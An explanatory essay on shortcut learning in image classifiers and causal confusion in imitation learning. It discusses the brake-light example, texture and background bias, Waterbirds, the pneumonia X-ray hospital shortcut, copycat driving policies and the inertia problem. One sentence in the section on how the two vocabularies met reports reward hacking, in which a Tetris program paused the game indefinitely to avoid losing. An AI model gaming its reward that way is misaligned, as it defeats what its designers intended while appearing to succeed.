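# Causal confusion in imitation learning as a form of shortcut learning

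## What are shortcut learning and causal confusion?

Shortcut learning and causal confusion are two ways a neural network can learn to depend on the wrong part of its input. The term shortcut learning comes mainly from research on image classification. A network that labels photographs of cows correctly may be responding to the grass around the animals, in which case it fails on a cow standing on a beach. The term causal confusion comes from imitation learning, in which a machine learns a task such as driving from records of an expert doing it. The network responds to something that accompanies the expert's actions without causing them, so it predicts the recorded actions well but drives the car badly.

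Several research groups now describe causal confusion in imitation learning as a kind of shortcut learning. How much that description explains depends on what "a kind of" means, and answering that requires some terms from both fields.

### Supervised learning and its tests

In supervised learning, a network learns from examples that pair an input with the correct output, such as a photograph with the label "cow". A loss function measures how far the network's output is from the correct one. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until the average loss is low. Engineers test the network on examples kept out of training, since it could score perfectly on its training examples by memorising them.

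Researchers usually make such a test set by splitting one collection of data at random. The two parts then come from the same distribution, meaning that each kind of example has the same probability in both. If nearly all the cows in the collection stand on grass, so do nearly all the cows in the test set. This test shows whether the network can handle new photographs similar to those it was trained on, but not whether it can handle different kinds of photographs, which researchers call out-of-distribution data.

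*Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a textbook by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), illustrates the gap with office workers. Suppose a network learns to recognise two colleagues, each of whom wears their own jacket in every training picture. Face and jacket are both cues, or properties that vary from example to example, and either is enough to identify the person in these pictures. The textbook calls this situation underspecification because the training data do not determine which cue the network should use. If the network relies on the jacket, it will misidentify a colleague who borrows the other's. The link between jacket and person was a spurious correlation, which the textbook defines as a co-occurrence that holds during development and breaks in deployment.

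### Four classes of decision rule

The standard account of shortcuts comes from Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, who treat any trained network as a decision rule linking inputs to outputs. They sort such rules into four classes, each lying inside the one before it:

- all possible rules, including useless ones;
- rules that fit the training data;
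- rules that also work on fresh data from the same distribution;
- the intended rule, which goes on working when the data change.

A shortcut is a rule that works on new data from the same distribution as the training data but fails on data from a different distribution. This differs from overfitting, where the rule fails even on new data from the training distribution.

To demonstrate shortcut learning, Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple network of three fully connected layers on small images that each contained a star or a moon. In the training images, stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left corner, and moons in the top left or bottom right. The network classified new images well when the shapes were in the same corners as in training. When the shapes appeared elsewhere, its accuracy fell to the level of random guessing. The network had learned to classify the images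 by location, whereas a person would have used shape.

Several other rules would have fit the same images. The moons in them are smaller than the stars, so counting white pixels would have worked until someone varied the sizes.

| Rule for telling stars from moons | Fits the training images | Works on fresh images of the same kind | Works when position and size vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "star" if any pixel is white | No | No | No |
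| Look the image up in a stored list of training images | Yes | No | No |
| Count the white pixels | Yes | Yes | No |
| Go by location | Yes | Yes | No |
| Go by shape | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The training images give no reason to prefer the last row to the two above it. The preference for shape comes from the people who set the task, and Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution depends on who is judging. The outcome also depends on the type of network. They say a convolutional network could not have learned the location shortcut, because it applies the same filters at every position in the image.

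### A formal definition

Wen, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *Fighting Fire with Fire*, turn this idea into a comparison of losses. Let P_in be the distribution that supplies the training data and P_out a different distribution on which someone later tests the network. Write L_in(θ) and L_out(θ) for the average loss, on each distribution, of a network with parameters θ. The intended solution θ* is the one with the lowest loss on the two distributions taken together. A solution θ_s is then a shortcut if

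L_in(θ_s) ≈ L_in(θ*) and L_out(θ_s) ≫ L_out(θ*).

In the star-and-moon case, the location rule and the shape rule both make almost no errors on P_in. On P_out, the shape rule still makes almost none, but the location rule is wrong about half the time.

Under this definition, whether a rule is a shortcut depends on the particular change in the data. If stars never left their corners, the location rule would not be a shortcut. The definition also identifies shortcuts by comparing losses, which does not show which features the network uses.

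*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) defines shortcut learning by the features a model uses. It divides the factors behind an observation x into u, those that causally influence the correct output, and v, all the rest. A model π takes a shortcut when its output y depends on v, so that π(y|x) ≠ π(y|u).

The two definitions usually apply to the same networks, but not always. A robot that relies slightly on the colour of the table has a shortcut in the sense of Xing and colleagues, even if no test ever makes it fail. Conversely, suppose a classifier trained only on daylight photographs fails at night on cows that a better-trained network would have recognised. It meets the loss definition, but it may have failed because it never trained on night photographs, not because it depends on an irrelevant cue. This matters for imitation learning because a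 policy also meets situations missing from its training records.

### Behavioral cloning

A policy is a function that maps what an agent observes to the action it takes. Behavioral cloning trains a policy by supervised learning: the inputs are recorded observations and the correct outputs are the actions the expert took. With N recorded pairs of an observation o and an action a, the training procedure looks for the policy π that minimises

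(1/N) Σ ℓ(π(o_i), a_i),

where ℓ is an ordinary loss function. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, a paper on using drivers' and players' eye movements in training, give the typical choices: cross-entropy, a standard classification loss, when the actions are discrete, and squared error when they are continuous quantities such as a steering angle. On paper, predicting "brake" from a camera image is the same sort of problem as predicting "cow" from a photograph.

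*Di-BM* (2026), a paper on robots that learn many tasks at once, calls the method the most widely used approach in robot learning. It also describes the rise of vision-language-action models, large policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements.

An engineer can test a behaviorally cloned policy in the usual way, by holding back some of the expert's records and measuring the policy's prediction error on them. Measuring this held-out error is a same-distribution test, because the expert was in control in both the training records and the held-out ones. Closed-loop performance is how well the policy does when it runs by itself and its own actions determine what it observes next.

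### The brake light

The best-known example of a policy that fits its training data but drives badly is a thought experiment in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). Two networks of identical design learn to drive from the same recordings. Network A receives images of the windscreen and the dashboard, which has an indicator light that comes on when the driver brakes. Network B receives the same images with the dashboard masked out. Both networks reach a low training loss, but only B drives well. Network A has learned to brake only when the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking.

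In a hypothetical recording of 1,000 frames, the driver makes ten stops of 30 frames each, and the light in each frame shows whether the driver was braking one frame earlier. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong in the first frame of each stop, when the driver is braking but the light is still off, and in the first frame after it, when the driver has released the pedal but the light is still on. That makes 20 errors, so the rule is 98% accurate. The same rule is useless on the road, because the network brakes only if the light is on, and the light comes on only if the network brakes. A car that sets off with the light off therefore never brakes.

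De Haan and colleagues explain the failure by dividing the variables in the observation into two groups. Some cause the expert's action, such as a pedestrian in the road. The others are nuisance variables, which do not influence the expert but may still correlate with what the expert does. The correlation comes from a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables correlate without either causing the other. In their diagram, the confounder is the previous state and action together. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) retells the example with the road hazard as the common cause, which makes the driver brake and so switches on the light.

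In both versions, the expert would drive on as before if someone switched the light on by hand. In causal theory, such an act is called an intervention, and what the expert is likely to do when the light is observed to be on is distinct from what the expert is likely to do when someone has switched it on. Behavioral cloning fits only the first. De Haan and colleagues argue that a policy needs the second to withstand every change in the observations. They define causal misidentification, their other name for causal confusion, as a cloned policy failing because it misidentifies the causes of the expert's actions. The telltale symptom is that extra information makes the policy worse, as the view of the dashboard does for network A.

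In the scheme of four classes, network A's rule belongs with the location rule for stars and moons, because it fits the training data and works on fresh expert data but fails later. People decide that shape is the right way to tell stars from moons, but the right rule for the driver depends on what actually made the expert brake, even if we can't determine that from the recordings alone.

### How the two vocabularies met

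Geirhos and colleagues wrote a year after the brake-light example appeared, but their discussion of agents is mainly about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a reward. They discuss two cases, neither of which involves copying an expert. The first is reward hacking, where a system collects reward in a way its designers did not want. For example, a program that was supposed to play Tetris paused the game indefinitely to avoid losing. The second is the gap between simulation and reality, where a robot adapts to details of its simulator and then fails in the physical world.

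Imitation learning researchers have themselves connected causal confusion to shortcut learning, largely through the copycat policy, an imitator that mostly repeats the previous action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this a more specific but widespread form of causal confusion. In *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022) describe it as both a kind of causal confusion and an instance of shortcut learning. They add that it is not overfitting, because the loss on held-out data is also low. In the same year, Wen and colleagues presented the cow on grass and the copycat driver together as examples of shortcuts. Banayeeanzade and colleagues later called the brake-light rule itself a shortcut.

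Not everyone treats causal confusion as a form of shortcut learning. *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) presents shortcut learning in robots as a misspecified causal model, which makes the causal error the broader idea. In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), Guo, Dong and colleagues note that one earlier paper rejected the causal diagnosis and blamed covariate shift, a change in how often inputs occur while the correct response to each stays the same.

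### Three senses of "special case"

This disagreement may be partly about words, because calling causal confusion a special case of shortcut learning can mean that it meets the definition, has the same causes, or responds to the same remedies.

The definition is the easiest of these to meet, and the brake-light rule seems to meet it, since its loss is low on the expert's records and high on the road. But the formula assumes that P_out does not depend on the network being tested. This holds for image classifiers, because a tester can collect photographs of cows on beaches in advance and show the same ones to every classifier. A driving policy's earlier actions, however, lead it into the situations it is tested on, so a different policy would be tested on different ones. It is an open question whether this is a detail of notation or a real difference between the two failures.

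A shared definition does not establish a shared cause, which would be a more substantial finding. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by telling apart subtly different colours, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and they lost the ability once the experimenters controlled for smell. This fits the definition of a shortcut, but it does not show that a rat's brain and a network's training procedure reach shortcuts in the same way. For networks, Geirhos and colleagues trace shortcuts to opportunities in the data combined with a learner's preference for easy solutions, which depends on its architecture, training data, loss function and optimisation method. Grass and the brake light may both be easy to pick up, but the driver switched on the light by braking, while the photographer did not put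 the grass under the cow.

Some remedies would work whatever the cause. Masking the dashboard fixes network A, and cropping out the background would stop a classifier from using grass, because a network cannot use input it does not receive. The success of both measures is therefore poor evidence of a common mechanism. A method aimed at one mechanism would be better evidence if it helped in both settings, and Wen and colleagues report gains from a single method on animal photographs and simulated driving. Guo and colleagues are less hopeful, even about imitation learning alone. They report in their review that each known instance of causal confusion has needed its own fix, except where the expert is consulted during training, a general remedy that requires more effort. They also report that no one has shown that a fix for one instance transfers to another.

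## Which shortcuts do image classifiers take?

Researchers have measured shortcuts most thoroughly in image classification, so it is a useful comparison for judging whether causal confusion is a kind of shortcut learning. Much of that work concerns two cues, the texture of an object's surface and the background behind it. Many of the experiments use ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories, or networks trained on it.

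### The cue-conflict test

A photograph of a cat shows both the cat's outline and its fur, so a correct label doesn't show which one the network used. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) first tested human volunteers and four ImageNet-trained convolutional networks on silhouettes and line drawings, which removed the texture. The networks did much worse than the people, but this may have been because they had never seen such images in training.

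The group therefore built images whose shape and texture matched different categories. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to give a cat the skin of an elephant, for example. They made 1,280 such images from 16 everyday categories, starting only from pictures that all four networks classified correctly. Volunteers saw each image for 300 milliseconds and then clicked on one of 16 category icons, following instructions that favoured neither shape nor texture.

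The score ignores answers that match neither cue. If n_s answers match the shape and n_t match the texture, then

shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t).

On images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, people chose the shape in 95.9% of the answers that matched either one. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, did so in 22.1%, and the other three networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%. Most people still called a cat with elephant skin a cat, but the networks usually called it an elephant.

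A network can classify many ImageNet images from texture alone. One that could read only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show most outlines, had the right category among its top five guesses for 70.0% of the images, against 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the category. After training on these stylised images, the patch-reading network reached only 10.0% top-five accuracy on them, while a ResNet-50 reached 79.0%. The ResNet-50's shape bias on the cue-conflict test also rose from 22% to 81%. The same architecture can therefore learn to rely on either texture or shape, depending on its training images.

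How engineers prepare those images also matters. Data augmentation alters training images at random to give the network more variety. One standard form cuts out a random part of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8% of it, and enlarges that part. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) suspected that such crops preserve fur but destroy outlines. When they cropped from the centre instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%.

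They then combined larger random crops with colour distortion, blur and noise, and trained for three times as long, which brought the shape bias to 62.2%. Answers matching the shape rose from 11.7% to 38.3% of all answers, while those matching the texture fell from 48.4% to 23.3%. But the same changes lowered accuracy on the standard test of ordinary ImageNet photographs from 76.6% to 71.1%.

Hermann and colleagues also tested whether shape is hard for convolutional networks to learn. They trained networks on images of large letters, each made of small copies of a different letter, to name either the large letter or the small one. The networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one. These networks could clearly use shape, though why a network relies on one usable cue rather than another is a separate question.

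### Does a network that prefers texture depend on it?

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the usual interpretation of the cue-conflict test. They object that the borrowed textures also carry colour and pieces of outline, and that style transfer spreads the texture over the whole image, including the background, while the shape occupies only part of it. They add that the volunteers answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape.

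They instead suppress one kind of feature at a time and measure how much accuracy remains. To disrupt shape, they cut each image into a grid and shuffle the pieces. A 3 by 3 grid breaks up the overall outline, and a 6 by 6 grid also breaks up the parts of the object. A filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges reduces texture, and conversion to greyscale removes colour. They tested 20 people and 12 networks on 800 images from 16 categories. The table gives the remaining accuracy as a share of accuracy on the unaltered images.

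| | Outline disrupted (3 × 3) | Parts disrupted (6 × 6) | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The basic ResNet-50 performed far worse without local shape than without texture. The network closest to people was a version of CLIP, which learns by matching images to their captions. This version is a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and combines information across all of them.

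Cue-conflict and suppression tests can disagree because the first measures which cue a network follows when cues conflict, and the second measures how much its performance drops when a cue is missing. Suppose a network gives each category three points if its texture is present and two points if its shape is. For a cat with elephant skin, "elephant" gets three points and "cat" gets two, so the network always follows texture and has a shape bias of zero. If someone smooths away the fur of an ordinary cat, "cat" still gets two points and "elephant" gets none. The cue-conflict test would class this network as wholly texture-biased, while the suppression test would show that it does not need texture. Both results would be correct, but the first matters when a cue becomes misleading and the second when a cue disappears.

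The groups also disagree partly because they divide images up differently. Geirhos and colleagues counted a picture of many bottles side by side as a texture, although each bottle has its own shape, so Burgert and colleagues would count some of that group's textures as local shape. The shuffling result is evidence against the strongest version of the texture claim. In the 6 by 6 grid, each piece is about 37 pixels wide, large enough to preserve fur or skin, so a network that needed only texture should have performed well. But shuffling also creates artificial edges, and smoothing leaves some texture behind, as Burgert and colleagues acknowledge.

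Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, criticise both designs. They show that many cue-conflict images are hard to recognise. When ImageNet-trained convolutional networks could choose from all their categories, they identified the shape in only 4% of the images and the texture in 21%. The shape-bias ratio does not reflect this, because a network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same score as one that gets 80% and 20%. Kim, Lee and colleagues also argue that Burgert's group did not fully account for low-level texture.

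An alternative benchmark presents shape and texture in separate, clearer images and records how high the network ranks the correct category. ResNet-50's texture preference is 0.49 on this measure, almost exactly neutral, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. Older convolutional networks therefore seem to follow texture often when style transfer puts it in conflict with shape, but they don't seem to recognise objects by texture alone.

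### Texture in newer models

Large models trained on broader data rely more on shape. Kim and colleagues measured a significant shape preference in OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and in DINOv2, which learns from images without labels. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) found that vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in text, also tended to rely on shape, though a prompt asking for the texture could shift their answers. However, *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that standard vision encoders still favour texture, and that training them with guidance from language moved them towards shape. *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (2026) found that other visual biases, including spatial and colour ones, vary widely between vision-language models and often differ from those of people.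 Prompts could change only some of these biases.

A model that normally prefers shape can still acquire a texture shortcut from new training data. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) laid artificial textures over small photographs from ten categories and varied the probability that the texture matched the category. They left several pretrained networks unchanged, including DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, and trained only a simple classifier on each network's output. They then tested each classifier on images whose texture belonged to the wrong category.

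On average, the classifiers followed the texture in 4.9% of these images at p = 0.10 (chance level), 29.3% at p = 0.75, and 85.5% at p = 1. When Park and colleagues trained whole networks instead, the benefit of starting with unreliable textures did not last. One pass through data with highly predictive textures raised the share of texture answers from 6.8% to 82.7%.

The strongest recent models have trouble with other visual cues. *CueClash* (2026) reports that they judge how objects are arranged in three-dimensional space by something close to their positions in the image. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 85.7% of 600 questions correctly from the image, but 95.5% when given the objects' ground coordinates instead of the image. The models may be using image position as a shortcut, but estimating depth from a single image is also difficult.

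### Animals in unfamiliar places

The example of the cow on the beach comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018). A commercial tagging service gave a cow in a pasture the label "cow" with 99% confidence, but returned only labels such as "water" and "beach" for cows by the sea. That test used a few hand-picked pictures. The main experiment used photographs from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by animals, so the background hardly changes from one photograph to the next.

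Beery and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs from ten locations in the American Southwest. They tested it on photographs taken on other days at those locations and on photographs from nine new locations in the same region, with the same species. The classifier mislabelled 19.06% of the animal photographs from the familiar locations and 41.04% of those from the new ones.

Background is the obvious explanation for the extra errors in new locations, but lighting, camera angle and sometimes the type of camera change too. When the group trained and tested on crops showing little more than the animal, the error rates fell to 8.14% in familiar locations and 19.56% in new ones. The gap shrank from 22 percentage points to 11, but the error rate was still more than twice as high in new locations. Either the remaining background was enough to cause the extra errors, or something else had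 changed too. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) raises a similar doubt about a newer benchmark that sorts animal photographs into easy and hard sets according to CLIP's accuracy. A drop in accuracy between the two sets does not prove that the background caused it.

### Swapping the background

*Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) isolated the effect of the background by cutting objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasting them into other scenes. The photographs were sorted into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and insect. In one test set, each object had a background from another image of its own class, and in a second, the background came from a randomly chosen class. Both sets contain the same traces of cutting and pasting, so the difference in accuracy between them measures the effect of a mismatched background.

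ResNet-50 scored 82.3% on images with matching backgrounds and 76.3% on images with random ones. The difference was 6 to 14 points across five networks trained on all of ImageNet, and 13 to 22 points across five trained only on the nine classes. Xiao and colleagues could not explain why the networks trained only on the nine classes depended more on backgrounds.

They also searched for the most misleading backgrounds. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the network predict the background's class, and a single insect scene fooled it on up to 52% of non-insect objects. Because they chose these backgrounds for their effect, the 6-to-22-point differences are a better guide to ordinary use.

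Backgrounds carry information about an image's class. Networks trained on backgrounds alone classified 40–50% of images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. Training on randomly swapped backgrounds made a network 17.3 percentage points more accurate on such images, but less accurate on the original photographs.

The effect persists in recent models. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, pasted objects into 1,137 scenes that ranged from closely related to the object to unrelated. They measured relatedness by how similarly ten trained classifiers represent the object's category and the scene's. In all 35 models they tested, accuracy fell as the scenes became less related, with a total drop of about 9 to 19 points. This included CLIP, although it learned from captions. When the object was removed, six representative models still named its exact category, out of 1,000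 possible categories, 13.3% of the time on average.

Bersch and colleagues examined some of the failures inside a vision transformer. In some, many image patches pointed to the right object, but the final answer was still wrong. A procedure that reused the patches recovered up to 5.7 points of accuracy. In these cases, the network had detected the object but lost it while combining the evidence. The steady decline depends on the measure of relatedness, since distances based on word meanings gave curves of a different shape.

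### How an average hides the problem

Overall accuracy can almost completely hide an image classifier's reliance on the background. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset to study this in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They pasted photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto scenes of water or land, usually matching the bird to its habitat. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

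The two kinds of bird and two kinds of scene make four groups, and worst-group accuracy is a network's accuracy on the group it classifies worst. A ResNet-50 reached 97.3% accuracy on average but only 60.0% on its worst group. Errors on the unusual groups barely lower the average because those groups are so small. Waterbirds on land make up about 1.2% of the training images, so in a test set with the same proportions, misclassifying all of them would lower average accuracy by only about 1.2 percentage points.

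The same network classified the training images correctly in every group. It had fitted the unusual birds it trained on without learning a rule that worked for new ones. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early, average accuracy was still 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy was 6.7%. A training method that concentrates on the worst group raised worst-group accuracy to 86.0%, so the photographs contained enough information to recognise the birds.

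More recent work starts from stronger image features. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026), a CLIP model reaches 92.9% accuracy on average and 88.9% on the worst group. That gap is much smaller, but the model had already been corrected for this problem with a method called AFR.

Waterbirds is also artificial, as *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) points out. Large vision-language models train on far more varied data and do not learn one fixed set of labels. They typically err by relying too heavily on an association that usually holds. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a model that reported an object in 56–65% of images that showed the object's usual surroundings without the object. Further training to weaken such associations cut the rate to about 12–23%.

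### The pneumonia classifier

Some shortcuts rely on cues that no person would think to look for. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on chest X-rays from two American institutions, Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They scored it by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the network ranks a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia above a randomly chosen one without. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

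The network was better at ranking new X-rays from the two institutions together, where it scored 0.931, than at ranking the Mount Sinai images alone (0.805) or the NIH images alone (0.733). It scored 0.815 on X-rays from a third source, in Indiana.

The hospital predicts the label because pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai X-rays, 34.2% of which carried a pneumonia label, against 1.2% at the NIH. In the combined collection, more than nine in ten of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, and about eight in ten of the other X-rays came from the NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image gives an AUC of 0.861 without using any information about the lungs.

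Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from. It was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from each of the two institutions. One clue was a small metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the image, but most regions of a typical NIH image were enough to identify its source.

This second network shows only that the information was available. To get better evidence that the pneumonia classifier used it, the group changed how common pneumonia was at each hospital while holding the overall rate at 5%. With equal rates, the classifier scored 0.739 on the two hospitals' X-rays and 0.732 on Indiana's. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, which made the hospital a much better predictor of the diagnosis, it scored 0.899 on the two hospitals' X-rays and 0.641 on Indiana's.

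### Errors that leave the next image unchanged

In all these cases the misleading cue, such as elephant skin or a metal marker, is in the image. The change that exposes the shortcut comes from outside the classifier, for example when a biologist sets up a camera in a new valley or a hospital in another state sends its X-rays. A wrong answer about one image does not change the next image. If the classifier mistakes a coyote for a bobcat, the next animal still walks past the same camera in the same light.

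An image classifier's errors add up without compounding, because its labels don't affect which photographs it receives next. At the 41% error rate that Beery and colleagues measured in new locations, a classifier would mislabel about 410 of 1,000 photographs, and it would mislabel the same 410 in any order. The brake-light network's outputs do affect its later inputs on the road, because its own braking switches on the light that appears in the frames that follow.

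## How does an imitator come to copy its previous action?

In the thought experiment, the brake light shows what the driver did a moment earlier. Few robots have such a light in view, but many get the same information from inputs such as their current speed or the last few camera frames. An imitator that relies on this information can learn to copy its previous action.

### Why copying predicts the expert so well

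A single camera frame doesn't show how fast the car ahead is moving, so engineers have good reason to give a policy recent frames too. Yet according to *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, several research groups found that their policies performed best with the current frame alone. With more frames, the policies predicted held-out expert actions better but earned less reward when acting on their own.

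The paper's explanation is that the policy copies its previous action, which should happen when the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and the policy can easily recover past actions from its observations.

An expert's consecutive actions are usually correlated because experts act smoothly. A driver who is braking now was almost certainly braking a tenth of a second ago. Copying the previous action is also more accurate when the system records actions more often. Suppose a driver switches between brake and throttle six times a minute. At one frame per second, repeating the previous action is wrong in 6 frames out of 60, or 10%. At ten frames per second, it is wrong in 6 out of 600 for the same driving, or 1%.

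The previous action is often easy to recover. Some systems supply it directly as an input. Otherwise, a driving policy can compare its two latest frames to work out whether the car was speeding up, slowing down or standing still.

The paper's example is a car waiting at a red light, which then turns green. The driver can only brake or press the throttle, so the recording is a run of "brake" followed by a run of "throttle". A policy that repeats the previous action is wrong only at the step where the driver switches, so it is 99% accurate on a recording of 100 steps.

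During training and held-out testing, the previous action always comes from the expert. If the policy misses the moment when the expert changes action, it is correct again one step later, because it then copies the expert's new action. When the policy drives the car itself, the previous action is its own. It brakes at the red light, infers from the last two frames that it was braking, and brakes again. It keeps braking after the light turns green because there is no expert to change the action.

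A policy that relied on the traffic light would be right at all 100 steps, so copying the previous action is slightly less accurate than the intended rule even on the expert's data. But the two rules differ at only one step in 100, so the data contain very little evidence for the better one.

### Adding the previous action on purpose

De Haan and colleagues tested this by adding the previous action to the input. They used five standard tasks: MountainCar, in which an underpowered car must rock its way out of a valley; Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot; and the Atari video games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. For each task, they trained an expert by reinforcement learning, recorded it, and trained two imitators with identical networks on those recordings.

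Only one imitator in each pair could see the expert's previous action. In MountainCar and Hopper, where observations are short lists of numbers, the action was one extra number in the list. The other imitator received random noise in place of that number. In the Atari games, the action appeared as a small white numeral in the corner of the screen, and the other imitator saw the ordinary screen.

All the imitators reached almost zero error on held-out expert recordings. The imitators that could not see the previous action approached the expert's score as the number of recordings grew. Those that could see it either needed many more recordings to do as well or never did. In Pong, the imitator that could see the previous action had lower held-out loss but earned less reward when it played.

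De Haan and colleagues also measured how much information each input in MountainCar provides about the expert's current action. The previous action provides 0.654 bits, while the two variables the expert actually used provide 0.377 and 0.707 bits. By this measure, the previous action looks more useful than one of the real causes, even though it is misleading.

The members of each pair differed only in their input, so the extra information must have caused the failures. But de Haan and colleagues added the cue themselves, so these experiments can't show how often such cues occur in ordinary systems.

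### Driving worse with more history

De Haan and colleagues used results from a driving study as an example of causal confusion that nobody had deliberately set up. The study, *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Devin and colleagues, 2019), trained policies on 2.5 million frames from the video game Grand Theft Auto V, with the game's own navigation system as the expert. Each policy chose among nine actions, which combined left, straight or right with fast, slow or stop. One of the two versions also received the car's recent path as input.

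Wang and colleagues tested the policies at eight places that were not in the training data. They did ten runs at each place, each lasting about ten minutes of game time. If a car was stuck for 30 seconds, the game's driver took over, which counted as an intervention.

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out expert driving (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Average distance between interventions | 144.92 | 268.95 |
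| Interventions per 100 m | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions per 100 m | 6.49 | 3.38 |

Perplexity here is the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the expert's action. If the logarithms are natural, the policy with history gave the expert's action a typical probability of 43%, and the policy without history gave it 37%. Although the policy with history predicted the expert's actions better, it drove about half as far between interventions and had almost twice as many collisions.

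This happened even though the training data included some examples of the expert recovering from errors, which Wang and colleagues had deliberately caused by adding random noise to the expert's controls every 30 seconds.

De Haan and colleagues call these figures strong evidence that causal confusion is common in realistic settings. The pattern matches their experiments, and a car's recent path reveals its recent speed and steering. However, the results varied widely (the collision rates were 6.49 ± 5.72 and 3.38 ± 2.55), and they don't show whether the policy with history was repeating its actions. The longer input may have caused it to fail for another reason.

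### The inertia problem

A policy can learn to copy its previous action even without seeing any past frames or actions. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) trained a network that receives one camera image, a navigation command such as "take the next right", and the car's current speed. The network needs the speed to tell whether to accelerate or brake, and a still image doesn't show it.

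In recordings of the expert waiting at red lights, a stationary car nearly always stays still in the next frame. The network therefore learns to associate low speed with not accelerating. When it drives and stops at a light, its own zero speed then biases it against starting again. Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem.

The experiments ran in CARLA, a driving simulator, with policies trained on 2, 10, 50 or 100 hours of driving. A failed trip was attributed to inertia if the car had stood still for at least eight seconds before time ran out, with no attempt to use the throttle. The share of trips that failed this way rose with the amount of training data, and in most conditions the best policies had trained on only 10 hours.

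More data usually helps a network, but Codevilla and colleagues point out that driving consists mostly of a few simple behaviours, with many rare events that each need their own response. Extra hours of recording therefore add ordinary driving faster than variety. Each additional wait at a red light, for example, adds hundreds of frames in which a stationary car stays put and only a few in which it sets off.

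As a partial remedy, they also trained the network to predict the car's speed from the image, so that it would learn visual signs of how fast the car should be going. In an unfamiliar town with unfamiliar weather, this raised the success rate from 66% to 90% on empty streets, from 54% to 56% in regular traffic, and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, but some cars still failed to restart.

Chance in training also mattered. Codevilla and colleagues compared two policies trained with the same data and settings but different random seeds, which determine a network's starting parameters and the order of its training examples. One tended to run into other vehicles, while the other often stopped when there was no threat and ran out of time more often.

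The eight-second criterion can't distinguish inertia from poor vision, since a car that doesn't detect a green light will also stay still. But if poor vision were the main cause, we'd expect more training data to reduce the number of stalled cars, and it increased the number instead.

### Are imitators more predictable than experts?

If a policy copies its previous actions, its next action should be unusually easy to predict from them. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* tests this on six simulated robots, using imitators trained to act on the two most recent observations. A small separate network learned to predict each action from the previous nine, once on the trained imitator's own runs and once on the expert's behaviour.

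The imitator was easier to predict than the expert in all six tasks. In Hopper, the mean squared error was 0.00107 for the imitator and 0.00860 for the expert. The error in predicting the imitator was about a third of the error for the expert in HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and about a fortieth in Humanoid.

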